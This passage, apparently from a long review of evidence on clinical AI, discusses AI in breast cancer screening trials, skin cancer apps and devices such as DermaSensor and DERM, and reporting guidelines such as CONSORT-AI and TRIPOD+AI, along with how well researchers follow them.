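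No one has reported mortality results from the trial, and a trial of this size could not have measured a difference in deaths. Screening in the UK prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among more than two million women, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman on the British trial described below. At that rate, screening 106,000 women once would prevent about 65 deaths compared with no screening, and the difference between two ways of reading the same mammograms would be a handful of deaths.

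### Other prospective studies

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, said in 2023 that others would need to repeat the experiment many times before drawing general conclusions. Several teams have since tested AI in live screening, but mostly without randomising women.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the largest study, PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany, 260,739 of whom were screened with AI support. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but it had rated it highly suspicious. Detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). The gain of about 18% is close to MASAI's early figure. However,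 the radiologists chose when to use the software. If they tended to use it for women who looked more likely to have cancer, the AI group would have had more cancers to find. The researchers adjusted for this as far as they could. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can work in ordinary clinics with many different readers, but weaker evidence of how much it increases detection.

The European expert panel also cites a non-randomised Danish study that compared screening before and after AI was introduced. Screening with AI detected 17% more cancers, with 32% fewer false positives and a 34% lower reading workload, but other changes over the same period could have contributed.

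In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the software and two radiologists read the same mammograms, so differences between groups of women did not affect the comparison. One radiologist plus AI did as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Hernström and colleagues report that detection rose by only 4% to 5% in that study of 55,581 women and in a similar Hungarian one. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain of 29% came from different software and from showing radiologists the AI's results while they read. If so, a programme that buys the software but uses it differently should not expect the same gain.

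*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, one of two British studies published in 2026, tested a later version of Google's system. On 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. They then evaluated the system silently, running it live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting care. This revealed that the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to recalibrate the cut-off.

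The other study took place in Scotland. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that AI increased detection by 10.4% and could cut workload by more than 30%. The team included the developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, according to a sponsored article with the same title in Times Higher Education (2026).

A second Swedish randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to select women for supplemental MRI. The software scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared, and the researchers invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to join. Those who agreed were randomly assigned to an MRI scan or no further test (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). The main outcome was a cancer that appeared between screenings, had spread to the lymph nodes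 or had an invasive part larger than 15 mm, over 27 months. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reported in December that the rate of such "early detection failure" was more than five times lower with MRI. This is a much larger effect than any in MASAI. However, the trial compared MRI with no MRI among women the AI had already selected, so it shows that scanning these women helps but not how much of the benefit comes from using AI to select them.

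### What screening programmes have decided

Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider introducing AI-supported screening. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they lack radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Hernström and colleagues had noted in 2025, before the interval cancer result, that some programmes were introducing it. No national authority in either country appears to have published a definitive ruling on its use. MASAI provides good evidence for using Transpara as the trial did, but not for using another product or letting the software clear women on its own. Norway and Australia are running their own randomised trials.

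In the United States, the immediate obstacle is money. Berg told Hall that nobody reimburses clinics for AI, which makes it hard to persuade health systems to invest. Some caution from American payers is understandable, since they paid for computer-aided detection for two decades and it did not help.

The UK has gone furthest in demanding its own evidence. Its trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. Fiona Gilbert, who ran the British trial of computer-aided detection in 2008, is one of its leaders. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the NHS will change its screening only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice. The trial started late. In 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported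 that it would start in April and test five AI products at 30 sites.

The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women, split into three equal groups by clinic day. In the first group, two people read each mammogram, as they do now. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed. In the third, AI reads each mammogram first and sends low-risk ones to one reader and high-risk ones to two, much as in MASAI. Each centre uses one randomly assigned product. Towards the end, the researchers will run the products on the same stored mammograms. This should let buyers compare products by name, which the Swedish tests did not allow because they kept the products anonymous.

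EDITH's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers will count AI as a worthwhile improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target they took from MASAI's 2023 results. They will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000; the difference in MASAI was about 1.5.

Interval cancers are only a secondary outcome, and the main analysis will come before the researchers have counted them. A full count cannot be ready before the end of 2031, because British women are screened every three years and the last participants are due to join in November 2028. The NHS could therefore learn that AI finds more cancers some years before it learns whether those cancers mattered, and it may face pressure to act on the earlier result. The radiologist shortage will add to that pressure. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists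 welcomed the trial but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

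## Skin cancer apps and devices

Some skin cancer tools give results without a doctor's review, unlike the AI in the MASAI trial, where at least one radiologist read every mammogram. People photograph their own moles and use an app to judge whether to worry, and in parts of England software can discharge a patient whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected cancer.

Melanoma, the most feared skin cancer, can spread early and kill. Basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas are much more common and less often fatal. A dermatologist usually examines a suspicious mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens, and may order a biopsy to find out whether it is cancerous. If a tool misses a melanoma, the patient may delay seeing a doctor while it grows. False alarms send healthy people to the same clinics, which can make melanoma patients wait longer.

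### The 2015 advertising cases

In February 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, acted against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. MelApp users photographed a mole and entered some details, and the app rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high. According to the FTC, MelApp's owner, Health Discovery Corporation, claimed that the app's accuracy was scientifically proven. The FTC said it had found no scientific evidence that Mole Detective, which cost up to $4.99, could assess melanoma risk accurately.

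American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a health claim before making it, so the FTC did not need to show that the apps gave wrong answers. The settlements barred the companies from saying that an app could detect melanoma unless they had "competent and reliable scientific evidence", as the law firm Kelley Drye reported in *FTC Settles with Health App Marketers for Unsubstantiated Melanoma Detection Claims* (2015).

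The penalties were small. Health Discovery had to pay $17,963 (Thibault, 2015, *FTC*), and the February settlements came to just over $20,000 in total (Dolan, *FTC fines two melanoma risk detection apps, MelApp and Mole Detective*). Two Mole Detective marketers refused to settle at first, and the last of them settled in August. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *FTC Targets Mobile App Makers over Cancer Detection Claims* that the FDA did not appear to have acted against either app. An advertising case can stop a company that has no evidence, but it is less effective against one that has a small, favorable study.

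### The 2020 review of smartphone apps

*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review in the *BMJ*, found nine studies of six apps. Most of the studies were small and flattering to the apps. Six studies checked the apps against laboratory analysis of the tissue, and three against experts' recommendations.

*AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*, an article in DocWire News, summarizes studies of SkinScan and SkinVision. SkinScan missed all five melanomas in a test on 15 lesions. In two studies covering 252 lesions, 61 of them malignant or premalignant, SkinVision had a sensitivity of 80% (95% confidence interval 63% to 92%) and a specificity of 78%. Two weeks later the *BMJ* published a correction explaining that the SkinScan in the study was a predecessor of SkinVision,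 not the product then on sale under a similar name. No peer-reviewed study of that product existed.

Even the 80% figure was probably too high. Physics World reports in *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* that clinicians chose the moles, experts took the photographs on study phones, and researchers excluded images the apps could not process. Photos that worried users take of their own moles, with shaky hands or hair in the way, are harder to assess. Many studies also had a form of verification bias, because they did not follow up lesions that an app had rated low risk.

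Freeman and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on these apps to detect every melanoma. They also wrote that the process for awarding such apps the CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in Europe, did "not provide adequate protection to the public". SkinVision had the mark. An editorial in the journal, summarised by the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service, described the regime as "clearly unsatisfactory" and raised the questions of who should produce and check the evidence for health apps, and who should monitor them after each software update.

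Six years later, there is more evidence, and it is still unfavorable to the apps. On 1 December 2026, researchers at Northwestern published a test of ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None met the accuracy benchmarks for both spotting suspicious lesions and ruling out benign ones. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) quotes Angela Lamb, a dermatologist outside the study, saying that one app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

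A Dutch randomised trial gave some of nearly 20,000 members of one health insurance plan free access to a skin cancer app. After a year, those given access were no more likely than the control group to have a skin cancer diagnosis, but they had made more visits about benign lesions, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. False positives explain the extra visits. If 1,000 people each photographed one mole and five of the moles were malignant or premalignant, an app with SkinVision's published accuracy would flag four of the five and 219 harmless ones.

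The trial does not rule out a benefit. Marlies Wakkee, who led it, told The Hospitalist that the number of cancers was small and that people in the control group may have been prompted to see their GPs. In a second phase, both groups get the app and the researchers follow them for longer.

### DermaSensor and the price of a low specificity

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a lesion and analyses how the skin scatters it. The device displays a recommendation to monitor or investigate the lesion, with a score from 1 to 10. The agency used the De Novo route, as it did for the Sepsis ImmunoScore three months later. The FDA's decision, *DEN230008* (2024), limits the device's use to physicians without training in diagnosing skin cancer. They may use it as a second opinion on a lesion they already find suspicious, in patients aged 40 or over,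 to help decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist, but not as a diagnosis.

The main study took place at 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia. DermaSensor reports that doctors there biopsied 1,579 lesions from 1,005 patients, and that 224 of the lesions were malignant. The device flagged 214 of the 224 cancers, a sensitivity of 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for the doctors. It also flagged about 1,075 of the 1,355 benign lesions, for a specificity of 20.7%.

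A positive result added very little information. Of the lesions the device flagged, 17% were malignant, compared with 14% of all the lesions tested. A negative result was more informative, because only 3.4% of the lesions the device did not flag were malignant. If the doctors had followed the device, they would have spared patients 280 biopsies but left 10 people with undiagnosed cancer.

In everyday primary care, doctors may use the device on lesions they would never have biopsied, and a much smaller share of those are cancers. In this table, the device's accuracy stays the same and only the prevalence of cancer changes.

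| Malignant lesions, per 1,000 tested | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Benign lesions flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (as in the study) | 136 | 6 | 680 | 17% |
| 50 | 48 | 2 | 753 | 6% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 777 | 2% |

In the bottom row, a doctor who referred every flagged patient would send about 40 people to a dermatologist for each cancer found. The real number may be lower, since the study's benign lesions had all looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and less suspicious ones should be easier to clear. Doctors can also use the score to refer more selectively. According to DermaSensor, 6% of lesions that scored 1 in its study were malignant, compared with 61% of those that scored 10.

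MedTech Dive reports that the device had a sensitivity of 98% for basal cell carcinoma and 99% for squamous cell carcinoma, but only 88% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the three. According to the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's special controls for this type of device require a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions likely to spread, unless the company gives a clinical justification for a lower figure. The controls set no minimum specificity, but the company must justify its figure.

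The FDA also requires evidence that doctors do better with the device than without it, which is more than it asked of sepsis tools. In a second, smaller trial of DermaSensor, primary care doctors' sensitivity rose from 67% to 88% when they had the device's result, with no significant change in specificity. That is the best argument for DermaSensor, because the doctors missed a third of skin cancers without it.

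MelaFind, an earlier device that the FDA had approved for dermatologists through its most demanding route, had a specificity of 10%. Its maker discontinued it because it led to unnecessary biopsies and had little clinical use, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-enabled devices equip PCPs to provide specialty care*. DermaSensor's specificity is twice as high, but its users have less training to judge when to overrule it.

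The Hospitalist reported that, as a condition of the decision, the FDA required the company to run another validation study after launch in patients demographically representative of the American population. Melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, so studies of ordinary size include too few cases to measure how well a device detects it in them. In June 2026 DermaSensor (2026) announced a European CE mark and a collaboration with the NHS.

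### DERM and conditional use in the NHS

The NHS already had a different tool, DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics. It assesses photographs that trained staff take with a smartphone and a dermatoscope lens after a GP has made an urgent referral. If DERM rates the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. Otherwise a dermatologist reviews the photographs.

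The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, at first recommended more research before the NHS used DERM, in its August 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*. After objections, a panel ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's own framework for early assessments, and that DERM would have passed if the committee had done so. The panel had no new accuracy data, but reached a different conclusion from the committee's findings on benefits, risks and safeguards.

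NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM, Skin Analytics' software for assessing skin lesions, for three years from May 2025 while the company gathers evidence. A health professional must also review the images of patients with black or brown skin, and services must monitor the software's accuracy. Skin Analytics must show every year that it is making progress on the evidence, or NICE may withdraw the guidance. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent, and suggests that a dermatologist check DERM's decisions at each new site before it works alone.

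NICE wanted to know how accurate DERM is compared with dermatologists who assess photographs remotely (teledermatology), how well it performs on black and brown skin, how many lesions it can assess, and whether it reduces face-to-face appointments. About a quarter of lesions are ineligible for DERM, for example because they are under hair or on the palms or soles. Two studies had compared DERM with dermatologists.

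| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity, DERM and dermatologists | Specificity, DERM and dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | Face-to-face examination | 96.0% and 93.8% | 45.0% and 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | Teledermatology | 94.0% and 97.0% | 73.3% and 71.9% |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. But neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent, and its sensitivity in DERM-005 could have been as low as 85%.

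In March 2026 NICE moved the comparison with teledermatology from its list of essential evidence to a list of evidence that would help. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) now rates the existing evidence for this comparison as "good indirect evidence". This is hard to defend when the direct evidence is so thin. Evidence on the effect on services and on accuracy on black and brown skin remains essential.

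*REAL-DERM*, a study by Southampton Clinical Trials Unit, should fill the gaps in the evidence. It is designed to compare at least 200,000 patients at up to 16 NHS trusts, half of them on pathways with DERM and half without. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, is not leading the study and will not decide how to interpret it. The study is not randomised, so differences between trusts could affect the result. It was still being set up in the summer of 2026, more than a year into the three years NICE had allowed.

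Adoption has moved faster. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that all 18 trusts in the South East of England began introducing DERM in October 2026, when 25 trusts were already using it. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that only the company has a duty to produce evidence, so a trust can use the software without contributing data. Skin Analytics (2026) also says that another version, DERM Zero, is certified for use on a standard smartphone. The studies NICE considered used trained photographers and a special lens, so they provide little evidence of how well DERM Zero will work on a phone.

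### Shorter queues or missed melanomas

Patient need is a strong argument for early use. NHS England reports that GPs in England made more than 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24, and that about 120,000 of those patients waited more than 28 days for an answer. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. Waiting for perfect evidence would also lead to deaths if, as Skin Analytics told NICE in *Consultation comments and responses*, a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent lists. A dermatologist who no longer has to see hundreds of harmless moles could reach those patients sooner.

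The company says DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer. By comparison, discharging every patient would be right 94% of the time. Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 of them cancers, with the 97% sensitivity in the company's NHS data and the 42% specificity in its economic model. It would discharge 395 people without cancer and two with it, and send 603 to a dermatologist. Two missed cancers in 1,000 is a low rate, and dermatologists miss some too. But across the country, it could mean several hundred people a year with cancer receiving a letter saying their lesion was benign.

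Having a dermatologist check each discharge would catch some of the missed cancers. NICE's assessors estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, or roughly two more cancers found per 1,000 referrals. At two trusts, however, the checking doctors overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, 160 to 200 of every 400 people discharged would go back in the queue. The check may be worth it, but it removes much of the saving that justified the software, and the NHS plans to drop it for most patients once a site is confident in DERM.

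It is also unclear how much AI would shorten the queue. Good teledermatology discharges many patients without AI, and NICE's experts feared that people with a rash or another harmless but painful condition would move from the urgent list to the routine one without a diagnosis. Skin Analytics now advertises an evaluation by Chelsea and Westminster Hospital that found 62% more dermatologist capacity, but the evaluation covers only one trust and does not show what happened to the patients who were sent away.

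Patients sent home on the basis of DERM's assessment matter most for safety, but they rarely have a biopsy. The company's data from 2020 to 2023 covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had both been assessed by a recent version in hospital services and had the final outcome needed to calculate sensitivity. REAL-DERM will use later diagnoses in NHS records, which should reveal some of the melanomas DERM missed. NICE is due to review the evidence after May 2028, and the South East's rollout runs until autumn 2029.

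## Reporting guidelines for studies of clinical AI

Several of the disputes so far concerned basic facts about the software that a paper left out or got wrong. The *BMJ* had to correct its 2020 review of skin cancer apps because two products had similar names. Google's breast screening paper omitted settings that outsiders needed to check it, and Swedish researchers compared three commercial mammogram readers without naming them. Journal editors, statisticians and clinicians have responded by writing reporting guidelines specifically for AI.

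### The reviews that exposed the problem

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review published in the *BMJ* in March 2020, examined studies that compared deep learning with expert clinicians at reading medical images. It found 81 non-randomised studies. Only nine collected their data prospectively, and six of those tested the software in a working clinic. The typical study compared the software with four experts. Outsiders could get the data for four of the 81 studies and the code for six.

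The claims were much stronger than the study designs justified. In 61 abstracts, researchers described the software as at least as good as clinicians. In 23 they called it better, and they did not mention in any of those 23 abstracts that prospective trials were still needed. In seven studies, researchers claimed that doctors could already use the algorithm, but only two of those studies included a prospective test in a real clinic. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the methods could well have distorted the results.

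They found only two published randomised trials. One involved 350 children at Chinese eye clinics. The software diagnosed cataracts with 87% accuracy, compared with 99% for senior consultants. It had reached 98% in an earlier non-randomised test.

Trials have since become much more common, but ordinary accuracy studies have changed less. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review of 75 studies of AI for sepsis in intensive care, found three with a prospective evaluation. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, from September 2026, covers 101 studies and rates none at low risk of bias. The human comparison groups may have grown. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer models, found that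 studies compared each model with 12 clinicians on average. But that review included only models tested on outside data, so it describes the better models in the field.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical medicine*, an overview of 161 systematic reviews of clinical AI, reports that only 49% of the reviews assessed the risk of bias in the studies they summarised.

### A guideline for each stage

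Medical journals already had reporting guidelines for most kinds of study. CONSORT, for randomised trials, dates from 1996. TRIPOD, for prediction models, appeared in 2015, when most such models were regression formulas that a paper could print in full. The AI versions add items that these older checklists lacked.

| Guideline | Published | Stage of evidence | Example of a study it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|
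| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building a prediction model or testing its accuracy | A test of Epic's sepsis model |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Measuring how accurately a test diagnoses a condition | DermaSensor's main study |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use with live patients | A sepsis alert's first weeks on one ward |
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Planning a trial | The protocol for Britain's EDITH trial |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Reporting a trial's results | MASAI |
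| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Building or testing a large language model | Software that summarises pathology reports |
| CHART | 2025 | Testing health advice from chatbots | A chatbot that answers patients' questions |

Guidelines for trials came first, although few trials had published results. When the CONSORT-AI team searched the American trial registry in May 2019, it found 316 registered trials of AI, of which seven had published results. Guidelines for accuracy studies, which were far more common, came later. The TRIPOD+AI team announced its project in April 2019 and published the guideline five years later. STARD-AI was under development in 2020 and came out in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines for health research (2025).

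### Who wrote them

The main guidelines were developed through a Delphi process, in which experts anonymously rate candidate items, see how the group voted, and rate the items again. A smaller group then meets to settle the final list.

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, describe how one team developed both SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. The team started with 29 candidate items. In the first round, 103 people rated them, and 91 of those people returned for the second. In January 2020, 31 people met in Birmingham for two days and voted on 41 items, keeping those that at least 80% supported. Another 34 people then piloted the checklists. The group included editors from the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet* group and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, staff of the American and British device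 regulators, patients, and employees of Google Health and AstraZeneca. CONSORT-AI added 14 items to the standard CONSORT checklist.

TRIPOD+AI had a larger panel, with 170 participants in the first round and 200 in the second, from 27 countries (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). Most were European, and one was from Africa. An item on whether researchers had involved patients and the public got 69% support, below the 70% threshold. The steering group kept it for discussion anyway, and the final meeting of 28 people included it in the checklist, which has 27 items divided into 52 parts.

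STARD-AI extends a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues began developing it with a literature review and a survey of international experts (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025).

### What researchers must now disclose

The simplest new requirement in CONSORT-AI is that researchers state which software version they tested, whether it matches the one in earlier studies, and whether it changed during the trial. The MASAI team reported testing Transpara 1.7.0, so a hospital can tell that the version now on sale is different.

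The requirements on input data cover how researchers acquired and selected the data and what they did when the data were poor or missing. The Toronto kidney model, which failed completely when the images arrived in a different file format, shows why this matters. In Liu and colleagues' consensus meeting, the item on poor-quality data at first got only 77% of the vote. The group reworded it, voted again, and passed it with 97%.

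Researchers must also describe how people used the software, including who handled the inputs, what training they had, and how the output affected decisions. Without that information, a reader of the Cleveland trial of Epic's alert would not know that a pharmacist had acted on the alert.

Another CONSORT-AI item, listed under harms, covers error analysis. Researchers must report the software's mistakes and how they found them, or explain why they did not look for any. Liu and colleagues were concerned that AI can make errors that no person would foresee, and that these errors could spread quickly if hospitals everywhere installed the same software.

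The last main item requires researchers to state whether and how others can access the software or its code, and with what restrictions, but they do not have to share either.

TRIPOD+AI has similar requirements for prediction models and puts more weight on fairness. Researchers must describe known health inequalities in the population and report accuracy for important subgroups. DECIDE-AI covers safety and human factors, such as whether staff can use the tool correctly. STARD-AI requires researchers to explain how the test would fit into an existing or new workflow, as a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* shows.

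Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models such as ChatGPT, which became popular after most of their work was done. TRIPOD-LLM fills part of that gap by requiring papers to report how developers tuned and updated the model and worded its prompts. But there is still no guideline for randomised trials of these systems. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, point out that CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), the settings that control how the model generates text, or how users accessed it. Two chatbots built on the same model can behave very differently if their system prompts differ.

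### Judging bias is a separate task

TRIPOD+AI lists what a paper must contain, and Collins and colleagues state that it "is not a quality appraisal tool". For judging whether a study's methods are sound, they refer readers to PROBAST+AI, a companion tool from 2025. The two come from one project, and *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* describes the plans for both.

Assessors use the first part of PROBAST+AI to judge the quality of the methods researchers used to develop a model, and the second to judge the risk that the accuracy reported in its evaluation is wrong. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, they answer 34 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that one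 bad rating in any of these four areas gives the whole evaluation a high risk of bias.

This makes PROBAST+AI a strict test. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes*, a July 2026 review, rated all ten of its studies at high risk. An earlier review of the same subject used the original PROBAST and found mostly low risk in its 13 studies, although only about a third of the studies overlapped.

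Poor reporting also makes bias harder to judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* did not use the AI version of PROBAST for that reason. Many of the studies it reviewed were old and left out technical details, so a bad rating would mostly have reflected missing information rather than proven bias.

### Six items and one sepsis paper

A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than the first but raised many false alarms. The study is a useful test of TRIPOD+AI because Wong and colleagues state that they followed the guideline, which one of them, Karandeep Singh, helped to write. The table compares six of the guideline's items with the main text of the paper. Some details may be in the online supplement.

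| TRIPOD+AI item | What the paper reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8a. Define the outcome and the time horizon | Sepsis-3, timed from when the patient first met the criteria; predictions judged over 4 hours, 12 hours and the whole stay | Met |
| 10. Justify the study size | Dates for each site, but no calculation and no reason why one site contributed two months of data and another 17 | Not met |
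| 11. Explain missing and omitted data | The reason for leaving out some first-hour cases and the share at each site; nothing on results missing later in a stay | Partly met |
| 12e. Specify the accuracy measures and the reasons for them | AUROC, sensitivity, PPV, calibration and others, with a reason for comparing sites at 60% sensitivity | Met |
| 16. Identify differences between development and evaluation data | Each site first trained the model on its own past inpatients; no dates, numbers or definition of sepsis for those data | Partly met |
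| 23a. Give accuracy with confidence intervals, including for subgroups | Intervals for every site; results by age, sex, race and ethnicity in the supplement | Met |

The failure on study size matters little, because 7,401 sepsis cases are plenty. The gap under item 16 matters more, because each health system ran a slightly different model, and a hospital that wants to match the best result needs to know what data produced it.

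Item 12e shows that a checklist can do little about a weak choice. Wong and colleagues meet the item by explaining that they picked 60% sensitivity partly to "simulate a highly sensitive threshold", but a threshold that misses four in ten cases is not highly sensitive.

A paper can also satisfy a checklist item with a wrong number. One item requires researchers to report how many participants did and did not have the outcome. The text of the paper gives 221,695 encounters without sepsis, but the figures for the four sites in its table add up to 219,690, which fits the total. The error changes none of the results, but the researchers and reviewers missed it even with the checklist.

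The biggest gap is unpublished development work. Item 22 requires researchers who report a model's development to provide the full model, or enough access for outsiders to run it. It does not apply to Wong and colleagues, who were evaluating somebody else's model, or to a company that never submits its development work to a journal. For Epic's own accuracy figures, Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.

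### Which journals require the checklists

Collins and colleagues want editors to require a completed checklist, with the page on which each item appears, and to enforce it. Few journals had done this with the older CONSORT-AI, although its team had written to the editors of more than 110 journals. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 AI trials published in 52 journals in the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. In May 2023, only two of those journals, *The Lancet Digital Health* and a *Lancet* gastroenterology journal, required CONSORT-AI, and *Ophthalmology Science* recommended it. The general CONSORT checklist was required by 28.

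The median trial met 90% of all the CONSORT-AI items, including those from the general checklist. Trials whose authors said they had used CONSORT-AI met 96%, but only ten of the 65 trials did so. Those that mentioned no guideline met 84%. Reporting was much worse on some items. Only one trial in five stated the software version, under half said whether anyone else could get the software or its code, and 31% gave access to the full protocol, which readers need to check whether the researchers changed their plans.

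Martindale and colleagues counted items that did not apply as met, which raises the scores. Several people who wrote CONSORT-AI also worked on the review, which helped with interpreting the items but meant they were partly judging their own work.

Ko and colleagues used a stricter method to assess 74 reports of generative AI trials published up to April 2026, nearly all of which tested large language models. They split each CONSORT-AI item into questions taken from the guideline's explanatory text, and counted the item as reported only if the paper answered every applicable question.

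| CONSORT-AI item | AI trials, 2020–22 (Martindale and colleagues) | Generative AI trials, to April 2026 (Ko and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 20% | 23% |
| Access to software or code | 42% | 42% |
| Human involvement in handling inputs | 97% | 34% |
| Error analysis | 77% | 36% |
| Which input data qualified | 74% | 4% |
| Handling of poor or missing input data | 63% | 0% |

The drop in the last four rows is probably due mostly to stricter scoring and the nature of the software. A chatbot accepts whatever a patient types, so an item about which inputs qualified does not fit it well. The two figures for access are the same, and that comparison is the closest to like-for-like because Ko and colleagues reduced access to a single question.

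Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. They did better on human interaction and data sharing, but major technical gaps remained.

### Prediction studies, and whether reporting has improved

Studies of prediction models do worse. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a review of 53 studies, those that used machine learning met an average of 28% of TRIPOD+AI, while those that used conventional statistics met 38% of the original TRIPOD. TRIPOD+AI's longer checklist may explain part of the difference. Reviews in other fields report an average of 60% for AI on sexual health in cancer patients (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*) and a median of 53% for software that detects heart defects in the womb (*Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities*).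 Researchers submitted all the heart studies to journals before TRIPOD+AI existed, so the score is a baseline and not a sign that they ignored it.

Studies of clinical AI often leave out the same information. In the intensive care review, 64 of the 75 sepsis studies gave an AUROC, but only 38 reported calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk develop the condition. A nurse deciding whether to act on a score needs to know its calibration at least as much as its AUROC. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* covers nine studies of software that reads breast cancer pathology reports. One fully described its approach to fairness, and eight did not mention patient involvement.

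There is no good evidence yet that the AI guidelines have improved reporting. Martindale and colleagues found no significant change over the two years they studied. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes an analysis in which Singh and colleagues scored abstracts from two 18-month periods on four TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four. Fewer than one in five gave confidence intervals, with no increase between the periods, and reporting of the number of participants got worse.

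It may be too soon to tell whether CONSORT-AI has improved reporting, since a trial that began when it came out could easily have taken years to publish. Evidence on older guidelines is somewhat encouraging. In Martindale and colleagues' data, the median trial met 92% of items in journals that required the general CONSORT checklist and 82% elsewhere. Those journals may simply have stricter editors, but requiring a checklist takes them little effort.

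### Too many checklists

By April 2024 there were 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI, according to *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*. Small groups of experts had written 11 of them without a broad consensus process. Some cover a single specialty, such as dermatology or dental research. A team testing a language model on mammogram reports could justify using TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM, the imaging checklist CLAIM or several others, and might choose the easiest to satisfy.

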